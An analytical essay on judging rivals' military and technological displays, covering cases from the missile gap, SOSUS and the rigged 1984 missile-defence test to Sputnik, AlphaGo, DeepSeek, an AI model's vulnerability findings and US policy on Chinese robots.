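UBTech said it was delivering a first batch of several hundred Walker S2 robots and aimed to deliver 500 by the end of the year. It also planned capacity for 5,000 a year by 2026 and 10,000 by 2027. An analyst who used the 2026 capacity to forecast output would be counting factory space, as the February 1960 National Intelligence Estimate did.

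Shipments are firmer evidence, since a customer has received a machine. *The Deployment Gap* (Cheung, 2026) reports that Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, a figure taken from its stock-market listing documents. Companies can face penalties for false statements in such documents, so the figure is better evidence than a claim made at a press conference. But it doesn't show how the robots are being used, and some may be performing at weddings, standing in university laboratories or waiting for repair.

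Reports of deployment need the same care. Cheung mentions a training base in Beijing with more than 120 robots in over 30 kinds of work. That is about four robots for each kind of work, which suggests trials more than regular production.

| Count | Example | Why it can exceed the next count |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | UBTech's planned 5,000 a year by 2026 | The company may not find enough buyers or parts |
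| Orders | More than 800 million yuan for UBTech in 2025 | Customers may cancel, and the maker may deliver late |
| Shipments | More than 5,500 by Unitree in 2025 | Many robots go to research, rental or entertainment |
| Robots in workplaces | More than 120 at the Beijing base | A person may be operating or watching each one |
| Robots working unsupervised | Neither UBTech's announcement nor Cheung gives a number | – |

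In June 2026 the Chinese government launched a programme to build the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids by the end of the year. The target is again a statement about what China could do, but the comparison with the missile gap is limited. Khrushchev secretly decided to build few SS-6s, whereas Beijing is publicly instructing state-owned companies to find uses for robots. The government can create much of the demand itself, which a rival would overlook by dismissing the target as another boast.

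An analyst can estimate how many robots work unsupervised by looking for what such work requires, as Inlow did with construction workers. A factory that relies on humanoids needs charging stations, spare parts and technicians, and it needs fewer people for the tasks the robots have taken over. She can ask the customer how many staff attend each robot and how many hours it runs between interventions. A second, larger order from a factory that has used the robots for a year would be especially good evidence, if no government had told the factory to buy them.

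## Work out whom the display was for and what was held back

When UBTech announced more than 800 million yuan of robot orders, investors, factory managers, Chinese officials and foreign governments could all read the announcement, and UBTech wanted something different from each. An analyst who can tell which audience mattered most to the makers of a display has a better idea of which way it exaggerates and what they left out.

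### Who gains from an exaggerated reading

How a state reveals a weapon is a clue to the intended audience. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, lists ways to do this, including speeches, parades, flyovers, arms shows, leaked press stories and deliberate displays to satellites. An army that leaves a new missile where only satellites will see it wants foreign analysts to find it. A televised parade reaches those analysts too, but it also impresses people at home. The date can also be a clue if the display comes just before a budget vote, a share sale or a summit.

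| Audience | What the party staging the display wants | Who on the receiving side may also gain from exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Money, at a higher share price | Shareholders who plan to sell |
| Customers | Orders | Managers who have already recommended the purchase |
| Home public | Pride and political support | Politicians who share the credit |
| Legislators | Funding | Members whose districts would build the system |
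| Allies | Confidence in its protection | Governments that would rather not pay for their own defence |
| The rival | Caution, concessions or wasted spending | Armed services and companies that want bigger budgets |

An exaggeration lasts longer when someone in the audience also stands to benefit from it, as the US Air Force did during the bomber gap. An analyst should therefore check who on her own side would gain from a high estimate.

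Appearance can mislead several audiences at once. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennas onto the upper decks, in plain view, while American designers stored missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more powerful, although the American technology was far superior. Holmes raises the same question about China's new destroyers, which resemble American ones and which Chinese specialists sometimes call "China Aegis" after the American combat system. In peacetime, outsiders can't easily tell whether the electronics are as good.

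Allies need to know that a country is both willing to fight and able to win, and speeches and official visits reassure them only about its willingness. Montgomery (2021), in *Credibility Controversies*, recommends holding realistic exercises and unveiling new systems, even if that sometimes gives up an advantage in a future war. Such a display can alarm a rival even when it is meant mainly for allies.

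### When a state reveals a secret weapon

Most weapons, such as tanks, still work after the enemy learns about them, but a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may stop working once the enemy knows about the flaw. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares such capabilities to the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all life if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, but deters nobody because the Soviets have kept it secret. A government that hides such a capability can't use it to frighten anyone. If it claims to have one, the rival may not believe it, and if it proves the claim, the rival may find a countermeasure.

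Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can benefit from revealing a secret capability, depending on how unique it is and how well the rival can respond. A capability is unique if the state has no other way to do the same job. Earlier scholars mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal such capabilities.

A rough calculation shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of finding a countermeasure once it knows the secret, and the state has no substitute. If the state reveals the capability, it can expect to lose 80% of the capability's military value. If another system could do half the job, the expected loss is 40%. If the rival is also slow to adapt and has only a 20% chance of finding a countermeasure, the expected loss falls to 10%, and a modest political gain could outweigh it.

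Green and Long give an example of each extreme. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence voice communications, which exposed Soviet lies about how the airliner was lost. The ability to listen was useful but hardly unique, and changing procedures and codes would have been expensive for the Soviets. At about the same time, according to East German intelligence sources, the Americans had a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Americans kept the programme secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

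A rival's best secret weapons are therefore probably not on display. An analyst who counts only what she has seen may underestimate the rival most in fields such as electronic warfare, where a single disclosure can ruin an advantage. Secrecy doesn't prove that a weapon is good either. Holmes points out that forces may use a weapon badly if they have never been able to practise with it in realistic conditions.

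A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long believe the United States did this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. It let the Soviets learn that stealth was real but apparently fed them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. That is consistent with the deception having worked, but the Soviets might have failed anyway, because stealth is hard to counter even for engineers who understand it.

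### Listening for submarines

The main case study in *Conceal or Reveal?* is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. These submarines were the part of the Soviet nuclear force meant to survive an attack, so the ability to track them was extremely valuable, and the Soviets had a strong reason to defeat it.

The Americans discovered the method in exercises against their own first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which they could follow by the sound of pumps and turbines that never stopped running. The US Navy began to make its submarines quieter. When the Soviet Union built noisy nuclear submarines, the Americans set up a network of underwater listening devices called SOSUS off their coast and in the narrow waters between Soviet ports and the open ocean, according to the Naval Submarine League, an American association.

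Early Soviet submarine-launched missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come fairly close to the United States and could be heard on the way. During the 1960s the Americans tracked them very successfully and told nobody. Both of Green and Long's conditions favoured secrecy, because the listening network would have been hard to replace and the Soviets could respond by building quieter submarines.

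The Soviets found out anyway from a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist. From the mid-1970s they gradually reduced the American advantage, and Green and Long write that the United States took years to recover some of its ability to track Soviet submarines. This is good evidence that the Americans were right to fear a countermeasure, because the secret came out against their will and the expected response followed. Soviet engineers might have made their submarines quieter without the spies, but probably later.

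Soviet missiles also improved, so the submarines could stay in "bastions", waters near home where Soviet ships and aircraft could defend them. Holmes attributes the use of bastions partly to better Western methods of hunting submarines and partly to an old Soviet preference for defence.

American officials meanwhile became more open about their intentions. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concludes that a reasonable analyst who read the official statements made since 1970 would infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets. These statements did not explain how the Americans would find a submarine, so they did not help the Soviets build a countermeasure. Moscow may have learned little from them anyway, since, as the same study notes, the Soviets might already have expected the Americans to do what the Soviets would have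 done with the same capabilities.

The case fits the theory well, but it is a single case about one country's choices. A government's silence is also easier to explain afterwards than to predict, since a government may keep something secret out of habit. Mahnken notes that governments often make such decisions by following standard classification rules, without weighing the advantages.

### Crises and bluffs

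A crisis gives leaders less time and stronger reasons to reveal something. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, 2024) presents a mathematical model from CSIS, a Washington research institute, in which an aggressor and a defender bargain without knowing each other's strength. The model gives three reasons to reveal a new capability.

- A state can substitute the revelation for direct military pressure, and hope that the rival backs down after revising its estimate.
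- A state can reduce the risk of war when a rival seems willing to gamble, by making the gamble look worse.
- A state can compensate for setbacks in a smaller war elsewhere, which might otherwise lead rivals to think that its forces are weak.

Keeping a weapon secret can be dangerous, as an incident in the Cuban missile crisis shows. On 27 October 1962 American ships forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface near Cuba by dropping practice depth charges and hand grenades. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, according to a 2021 paper by John LaMonica, an American air force officer, for CSDS, a US Air Force research centre. The Americans assumed it had none, because that type of submarine normally didn't. The captain said he meant to prepare the torpedo for firing, but a senior officer on board talked him out of it. The torpedo could not deter sailors who did not know it existed.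 Announcing it might have made them more cautious, but it might also have led Washington to treat the submarines as a much bigger threat.

A state can stage a display for any of these reasons even if the weapon does not work. If the rival believes the display, it loses as much confidence as it would if the weapon were real. The third reason should make an analyst especially suspicious, because a state whose army has just performed poorly has a strong need for an impressive new weapon, whether or not it has one. The CSIS model therefore helps predict when displays will happen, but a display's timing is weak evidence that the weapon is real.

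Green and Long's account is more useful for detecting a bluff. A state with a unique capability that its rival could easily counter loses a lot by revealing it, whereas a bluffer has no such secret to lose. To use invented figures, suppose a state with such a weapon would boast of having it one time in ten, and a state without one would make the same boast one time in four. The boast then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so an analyst who started with even odds should lower the probability that the weapon exists to about 29%. The argument is weaker if the leader cares more about prestige than about winning a war, or if the weapon would be hard to counter.

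A bluffer risks exposure, as Khrushchev discovered when American satellites failed to find the missiles he claimed to have. Mahnken still sees advantages in hinting at weapons that may not exist, and in showing off technical dead ends so that a rival wastes money countering them. He also warns Americans against spending limited resources on exaggerated Chinese and Russian threats. Both suggestions are sensible for one side, but if both sides follow the first, each has to work harder to tell what the other has.

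### The 1984 missile-defence test

The Homing Overlay Experiment, which Mahnken uses as a case study, was four flights in which the US Army tried to destroy a missile by colliding with it. Earlier interceptors had needed nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to destroy a missile without them. The new interceptor used an infrared sensor to detect the target's heat and a computer to steer towards it. Just before impact, it spread a 13-foot net of metal spokes.

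The Army's first three interceptors missed. On 10 June 1984 it launched a fourth from the Marshall Islands at a target fired from California, 4,500 miles away. To make the test more realistic, the crew waited to launch until ground radars had picked up the target, about 20 minutes into its flight. The two collided at a combined speed of more than four miles per second, according to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by the historical office of the Army's missile-defence command. The hit let the Pentagon say it had hit a bullet with a bullet, a year after President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars.

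In August 1993 The New York Times published allegations by four unnamed former officials that the test was a fraud. *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) describes their claim that radio beacons on the missiles had guided them together. One scientist said Congress would have cut hundreds of millions of dollars from the programme if the fourth attempt had failed. *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the officials also said false information meant for the Kremlin had reached Congress and helped persuade members to spend more. Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defence in 1984, called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd".

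The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that a deception plan had existed but did not affect the successful test. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) reports that the plan was to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet views of American missile defence. The Army put explosives on the target so that it would blow up even if the interceptor missed. The planners also hoped to affect arms control talks and Soviet spending on countermeasures, according to European Stars and Stripes' *Star Wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive Soviets* (1994).

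The explosives would have made the test very weak evidence that the interceptor worked. Suppose a good interceptor hits 60% of the time and comes close another 35%, while a poor one hits 5% of the time and comes close another 50%. Without explosives, the target is 12 times as likely to explode with the good interceptor as with the poor one. With them, the target also explodes on a near miss, so it explodes 95% of the time with the good interceptor and 55% with the poor one, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. A Soviet analyst who did not know about the explosives would still have put the ratio at 12.

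In practice the interceptors missed by too much to fool anyone. GAO's summary states that the deception plan covered the first two flights and that the Pentagon dropped it before the third. European Stars and Stripes counts three flights, but GAO's summary is the better source because it reports the auditors' own findings. It adds that some of the deception equipment stayed on the target afterwards, which may explain the different counts.

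For the fourth flight, GAO examined whether the missiles had really collided, whether the interceptor had a hidden guidance system and whether the target was suitable. It concluded that they had collided and that the impact, not explosives, had destroyed the target. The target carried a radar beacon, but this was for tracking from the ground, and the interceptor had no receiver for the signal. The interceptor had steered by its infrared sensor, as the Army said.

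However, the Pentagon had made the target easier for that sensor to see and had not told Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and it concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the result. David Pryor, the Democratic senator who had requested the investigation, remained convinced that the change was part of a pattern of deception.

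GAO was right that an early experiment can fairly use an easy target. But the test was stronger evidence that the interceptor could steer into a target it had found than that it could find an ordinary one, because an enemy would not make his warheads more visible. Members of Congress needed to know this difference when deciding whether to pay for a national missile defense. The Army's 2007 account quotes the finding that the experiment "was not rigged" but leaves out the deception plan and the change to the target.

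The plan could easily have misled Congress even if nobody intended it to. Congress would have heard about the same explosion as Moscow, and the Pentagon never told Congress about the plan. If the first or second interceptor had come a little closer, members would have voted on funding believing in a success that had not happened. Officials who stage a deception for a rival can avoid this only by telling some legislators in secret, and those legislators must then keep quiet while their colleagues vote on false information. Pryor warned in 1993 that if the allegations were true, nobody would have any confidence in Pentagon test results.

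The former officials claimed that the wider deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. The explosives can't have contributed, because they never turned a miss into an apparent hit. The real collision and other false information about the programme may have contributed, but GAO's inquiry covered only the four flights.

### Claude Mythos Preview

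On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system) in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders repair the affected software. According to Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Anthropic published summaries of the model's performance on standard tests, but shared the details of unrepaired flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder informs those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

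Anthropic had good reason to hold back the details, since publishing them would have helped attackers as well as defenders. The announcement resembled the American handling of stealth because it revealed what the system could do but not the particular weaknesses it had found. But while a spy agency may keep a flaw secret so that it can go on using it, Anthropic aimed to help defenders repair the flaws. It was destroying their value as weapons, as a company would if it meant its warning seriously.

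Sam Altman later called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. He runs OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, and gains if customers think the model's abilities are exaggerated. But his criticism has some merit, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers that the product is very powerful, and it may profit if they believe it.

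A rival can judge the announcement better by asking which audience needed each part of it. Software makers needed the details of the flaws to repair them, and the software's users needed to know that repairs were urgent. Hardly any of them needed the model's test scores to install a repair. The scores helped governments and security teams judge how soon other models might find similar flaws, but prospective customers would also want to see them.

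Restricting access is weak evidence of how good the model was. Holding back a poor model sacrifices much less revenue than holding back an excellent one, so a company with a poor model could easily do the same. A company might also delay a release because a model is unfinished or too expensive to run. The flaws are much better evidence, because a company can't invent a flaw in somebody else's program. Once software makers have repaired the flaws, outside engineers can examine each one and judge how serious it was and how long human experts had overlooked it.

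So Altman's remark can be true of how Anthropic presented the model without casting doubt on the vulnerabilities. A software maker that dismissed the warning as an advertisement would have left its customers exposed. An investor who took it as proof that Anthropic was far ahead would have gone beyond the evidence, because the announcement did not show what other companies' unreleased models could do.

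Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving selected security specialists access to its models. Ding, who works at Renmin University in Beijing, cautions that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. The expansion looks like a response, but the programme had been running since February. Ding treats the warning as evidence of both a real hazard and Anthropic's progress, and uses that reading to build a formal model of how warnings can spur rivals. This is one Chinese academic's view, and it doesn't show what the Chinese government concluded.

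Rivals and defenders would also want to know how much each discovery cost and how much Anthropic's engineers helped the model. If finding one serious flaw takes a million dollars of computing and a team of specialists, only a few governments and large companies could use the method, but if it takes fifty dollars and a short instruction, almost any criminal could.

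## How a demonstration becomes policy: Sputnik, AlphaGo, DeepSeek and the dancing robots

Ding's caution about OpenAI's release plans applies to governments too. When a new law follows a rival's display, officials may have written it in response, or they may have drafted it a year earlier and waited for a good moment. An analyst can try to tell which happened by asking four questions about each measure.

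1. Did the people who made the decision cite the display?
2. Did money or law follow?
3. Had someone already planned the measure?
4. Who gained by citing the display?

Public citations of a display are weaker evidence of its influence than they look, because advocates mention vivid events whether or not those events changed anyone's mind. Suppose an official who was influenced by the display mentions it 90% of the time, and an official who wanted the measure anyway mentions it 60% of the time. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises an analyst's belief that the display influenced the official from 50% to only 60%. Silence has a ratio of 0.25 (10% divided by 40%), which lowers that belief from 50% to 20%. Private papers are usually more informative than speeches, because their writers have less reason to perform.

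A display can influence a programme that was already planned by bringing it forward, enlarging it or getting it past opponents who had blocked it. The analyst should therefore compare the programme's date and size with those planned before the display.

### Sputnik, 1957

Sputnik was a metal sphere weighing about 84 kilograms. Amateurs around the world could pick up its radio signal, so nobody had to take Moscow's word for the launch. A month later, on 3 November 1957, the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed 508 kilograms and carried a dog. The satellite the United States was preparing weighed about 10 kilograms.

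The Sputnik launches were strong evidence that Soviet rockets had enough thrust for an intercontinental missile. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second. A warhead fired 10,000 kilometres, slightly more than the distance from the Soviet launch site to New York, has to leave its rocket at about 7.2 kilometres per second. A rocket that can orbit a satellite can therefore carry a heavier load than that satellite from one continent to another.

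A missile also needs a warhead that survives the heat of re-entry and lands near its target, and a crew that can launch it quickly. Sputnik tested none of this. The dummy warhead had broken up on the way down in both of the Soviet missile's full-range flights that August and September. A satellite does not have to survive re-entry, so the launch displayed the working rocket without exposing this problem. The launch also did not show how many missiles the Soviets had, and they turned out to have hardly any.

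On 8 October, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told President Eisenhower that the Army could have launched a satellite with its own rocket a year or more earlier. The administration had kept the satellite programme separate from military missiles, partly to stress its peaceful purpose. Quarles added that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", because Sputnik had established that satellites were free to fly over other countries. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", although it proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket.

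His private and public assessments were therefore similar, and both were about right. But what he said in public did little to calm the press or Congress. Eisenhower could not mention the secret U-2 photographs that informed his view, and on 6 December the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the pad in front of television cameras. The physicist Edward Teller compared Sputnik to Pearl Harbor. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings in November, after an aide told him that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president.

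Several large measures followed within a year.

| Measure | Date | Money | What existed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra defence funds, largely for missiles and warning systems | Requested January 1958 | About $1.3 billion | The Atlas, Titan and Polaris missile programmes |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for advanced military research | February 1958 | About $520 million at the start | Separate programmes in each armed service |
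| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Law signed July 1958, opened in October | About $145 million spent in fiscal 1959 and $5.9 billion in 1966 | A smaller agency for aeronautics research |
| National Defense Education Act | September 1958 | About $1 billion over four years | Education bills that Congress had failed to pass |
| National Science Foundation grants | Fiscal 1959 | $134 million, up from $40 million the year before | The same foundation, founded in 1950 |

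ARPA passes the test most clearly. The new secretary of defence, Neil McElroy, proposed it within weeks of the launch, and the armed services did not want it. Federal aid to education was already an old proposal, but Sputnik probably explains why the education act passed in 1958. Stewart McClure, a Senate committee official, later recalled telling his chairman that the aid could finally pass if they tied it to defence, and he claimed credit for the bill's title.

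Sputnik's main effect on American missile programmes was to speed them up. Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, had already been given top priority in 1955. After Sputnik the Navy moved the planned date for the first Polaris submarine from 1963 to 1960. Total defence spending rose only from about $46.8 billion in fiscal 1958 to $48.1 billion in 1960, because Eisenhower resisted larger increases. In November 1957 a committee he had appointed that spring proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on shelters and other civil defence. He rejected most of the proposal. NASA's huge budget of 1966 also owed more to President Kennedy's 1961 decision to send people to the Moon than to Sputnik. Kennedy made that decision weeks after the Soviets put the first man into orbit.

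The benefits were substantial. The education act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and teaching in science and foreign languages. ARPA later funded the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. Physicists at Johns Hopkins University tracked Sputnik from the changing pitch of its signal, then realised that a receiver on the ground could find its own position by the same method. Their idea became Transit, the first satellite navigation system. The precedent that Quarles had noticed also made it easier for the United States to fly the Corona satellites, which ended the missile gap.

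The downsides are clearest in the medium-range missiles. The Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter did nearly the same job, and the Pentagon had intended to choose one, but in November 1957 it ordered both into production. The United States then stationed Jupiters in Turkey, where they alarmed Khrushchev and became part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

Better science teaching would have been worth paying for even if the Soviets had been far behind, but a second medium-range missile was worth its price only if the danger was as great and urgent as people feared. A government that is unsure what a display means can reasonably begin with measures it won't regret if the rival turns out to be weak.

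### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. Many experts had expected machines to need another decade. The match was an unusually informative demonstration because DeepMind announced the five games in advance, played them live against an opponent it did not control, and lost one. In May 2017 an improved version beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, by three games to none in Wuzhen, a town in eastern China.

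On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), and many writers have since repeated that the matches prompted the plan.

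Some direct evidence supports the claim. The New York Times reported in July 2017 that two professors who had advised the government on AI said Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians. Chinese military writers also discussed what AlphaGo implied for command decisions in war. The 2017 plan was much more ambitious than earlier Chinese policies on AI, so AI had become a higher priority in the 16 months since the match in Seoul.

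But the policy had begun before the games. In July 2015 the State Council named AI as one of 11 priorities in its "Internet Plus" programme for modernising industry. China's legislature approved a new five-year plan on 16 March 2016, the day after Lee Sedol's last game. The plan mentioned AI among the technologies to develop, and the match came too late to have prompted this.

Ke Jie's defeat can't have prompted the 2017 plan either. It came only about six weeks before the State Council finalised the plan on 8 July, far too short a time for so many ministries to agree on one. Officials had also decided earlier that year to make AI a major national research project. The leadership stopped Chinese media from broadcasting the Wuzhen games live, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to use them to rally the public.

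The American government is another plausible influence. In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, including a strategy for federal research, and the Chinese plan's introduction refers to the strategies of other developed countries but not to AlphaGo. This omission is less informative than the one in the earlier example, because a State Council plan would rarely name a foreign company's product, even one that had influenced it.

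Several people had reasons to prefer the AlphaGo story. Chinese researchers wanted funding, and Kai-Fu Lee's firm invests in Chinese AI companies. The story is also useful in Washington, where advocates of American spending cite China's plan as proof of a race. In his written testimony of March 2026, Fenkell calls data dominance a pillar of China's "AI Master Plan". Most likely, the Seoul match helped advisers win the leadership's attention for a policy that ministries had already started, which made the plan bigger or earlier. Chinese officials' papers could show how much bigger, but they are not public.

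### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, published a language model called V3 in late December 2024. In its technical report, the company stated that the final training run had used 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on several standard tests. Anyone could download it, so outsiders could check much of what it did.

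The following weekend DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss of value for any company until then. Investors had reasoned that if a good model cost $6 million, a figure that had been public for a month, AI companies would need far fewer chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump said it should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

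DeepSeek's figure was honest but narrow in scope, and many people compared it with the whole budgets of American laboratories. That is like comparing one restaurant's ingredient bill for an evening with another's annual accounts. Within days the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had servers costing about $1.6 billion over their lifetime. Treating that estimate as the cost of one model would also be misleading, because the company used the servers for much more.

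It is fairer to compare one training run with another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports, so he had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. If his figure is right, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, not a hundred times, than an American one from some months earlier. That is impressive but close to the usual fall in costs over such a period.

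The same confusion returned that September, when DeepSeek's researchers reported in the journal *Nature* that training R1 had cost $294,000, a figure that covered only the extra training on top of V3.

American companies did not cut their spending. Microsoft had announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres that fiscal year, and it kept to the plan. On 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Stargate was unlikely to be a response to R1, although some people took it for one. R1 had come out only the day before, which was too little time to put together a project of that size, and the panic had not yet begun.

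DeepSeek had a clearer effect on what Congress discussed. On 8 April 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", according to Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *Transcript*. On 25 June Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, announced a bill to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. "DeepSeek is sending our data straight into the hands of the CCP", he said, meaning the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on China, 2025). That objection would be just as strong if the model had cost $6 billion. DeepSeek's sudden popularity gave a Chinese company Americans' data and gave lawmakers a company to name, so the display plausibly led to the bill even though the cost claim did not.

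DeepSeek's effect on export controls is harder to establish. In January 2025 leading members of the same committee cited DeepSeek when they urged the administration to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The administration required licences for the chip in April, but officials had been considering a restriction before R1 appeared. The administration let sales resume in July, so if DeepSeek did bring about the restriction, the effect lasted three months.

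Lawmakers still cite the episode, but they draw different lessons from it. At the House hearing of March 2026, Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, said DeepSeek's model matched the best American ones at a "claimed cost" far below what American competitors had spent, according to IANS's *US warns of China AI, robot threat*. Vince Fong, who chaired that day, said DeepSeek "stole from" American companies rather than simply outcompeting them, according to Nimitz Tech (2026). He meant distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026), Fong says more cautiously that DeepSeek "appeared to have" done this.

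Garbarino was right to use the word "claimed". If Fong's charge is true, DeepSeek could not have done as well without American models to learn from. But R1 would be just as capable, and DeepSeek's ability to copy quickly and cheaply would still make it a rival.

### From the gala to Capitol Hill

By March 2026 many people in Washington were worried about Chinese robots. The dates let us check how much of this worry began with the Spring Festival gala.

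| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House Select Committee on China asks the administration to examine Chinese robot makers' alleged support for the Chinese military |
| 3 February 2026 | Three members of the House introduce a bill to create a national robotics commission |
| By 13 February | The Pentagon adds Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, then withdraws the list |
| 16 February | Unitree's robots perform at the gala |
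| 17 March | A House Homeland Security subcommittee holds a hearing on DeepSeek and Unitree |
| 3 June | Members of the House introduce the GUARD Act, aimed at Chinese walking robots |
| 4 June | Four senators introduce their version of the commission bill |
| 8 June | The Pentagon lists Unitree again |
| 28 July | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bars new models of foreign mobile robots |

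The commission bill came 13 days before the gala. The commission would have 18 experts to assess American competitiveness in robotics and recommend policies (Office of Rep. Jennifer McClellan, 2026). The bill's main sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a Republican (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 7334*, 2026). In April, two months after the gala, he argued for it in a statement published by the House Science Committee. He cited billions in Chinese investment and a strategy to dominate the market, and did not mention the show. The Senate version also had sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *National Commission on Robotics Act*, 2026).

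### What the witnesses said, and what they sell

Fenkell was one of four people who testified on 17 March. His written statement is mainly about data and does not include his spoken remark about robots doing karate, which newspapers quoted. In the statement, he gives estimates from Scale AI's own analysis that China holds roughly 90% of the commercial market for robot training data and produces it 60% more cheaply than American companies can. He concludes that "we must also win on data", and asks Congress to investigate the risks of Chinese data and pay for government-wide data infrastructure. Scale AI sells data and helps governments use AI.

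Matthew Malchano, a vice president of Boston Dynamics, mentioned the gala in his written testimony. He said that the performance by 49 Unitree humanoids showed "a high degree of confidence in placing fast-moving robots next to child performers". This is a sensible reading, since he drew no conclusions about factory work. He gave the gala one sentence and spent more of his statement on sales. Spot, his company's robot dog, led the market among American universities from 2020 to 2022, he said, but cheaper Chinese robots, particularly Unitree's, took over within 12 to 18 months. He was describing customers that Boston Dynamics had lost, so he had first-hand knowledge and a commercial motive.

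Michael Robbins spoke for the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade body whose members include Boston Dynamics. The fourth witness, Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was the only one who did not represent a company or an industry association. According to Nimitz Tech, he told the subcommittee that China already led in robotics through manufacturing, investment and deployment. He also recommended restricting Chinese systems in sensitive places, so the case for action did not come only from industry.

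The senior Democrat present, James Walkinshaw, agreed that China was a serious threat but blamed the administration for cutting staff at the agencies responsible for cybersecurity, science funding and technical standards, and for letting advanced chips go to China. The same fear of a rival's strength can lead to different policies. Congress could ban imports, hire scientists or admit more foreign engineers.

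### Grounds that do not depend on the show

Suppose the gala had never happened. Washington would still have had three reasons for concern.

The first is market share. AP puts China's share of the world market for humanoids at roughly 85%, close to the MERICS figure for output. In testimony to another House subcommittee on 22 July, Robbins (2026) cites drones as a precedent. By the time the United States imposed restrictions, the Chinese company DJI made 96% of the drones that researchers detected in American airspace, and police forces and businesses depended on them. He wants Congress to act while Chinese robots are rare, because restricting a product is more disruptive when more people already own it.

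They are rare. By Robbins's figures, China supplied roughly $30 million of America's industrial robot imports in 2024, about 4% of the total. His argument about the drawbacks of waiting is sound, but acting early also means acting when there is least evidence of harm. The same argument would justify restricting almost any new Chinese product that might become popular.

Security flaws are a stronger ground. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the government's security assessment cites three incidents:

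- In April 2025 a report described a possible pre-installed backdoor in a robot dog, which gave outsiders its cameras and full control.
- In September 2025 researchers published a way to take over a Unitree robot and use it to search for others nearby.
- In early 2026 a flaw exposed thousands of household robots, including live camera feeds and maps of people's homes.

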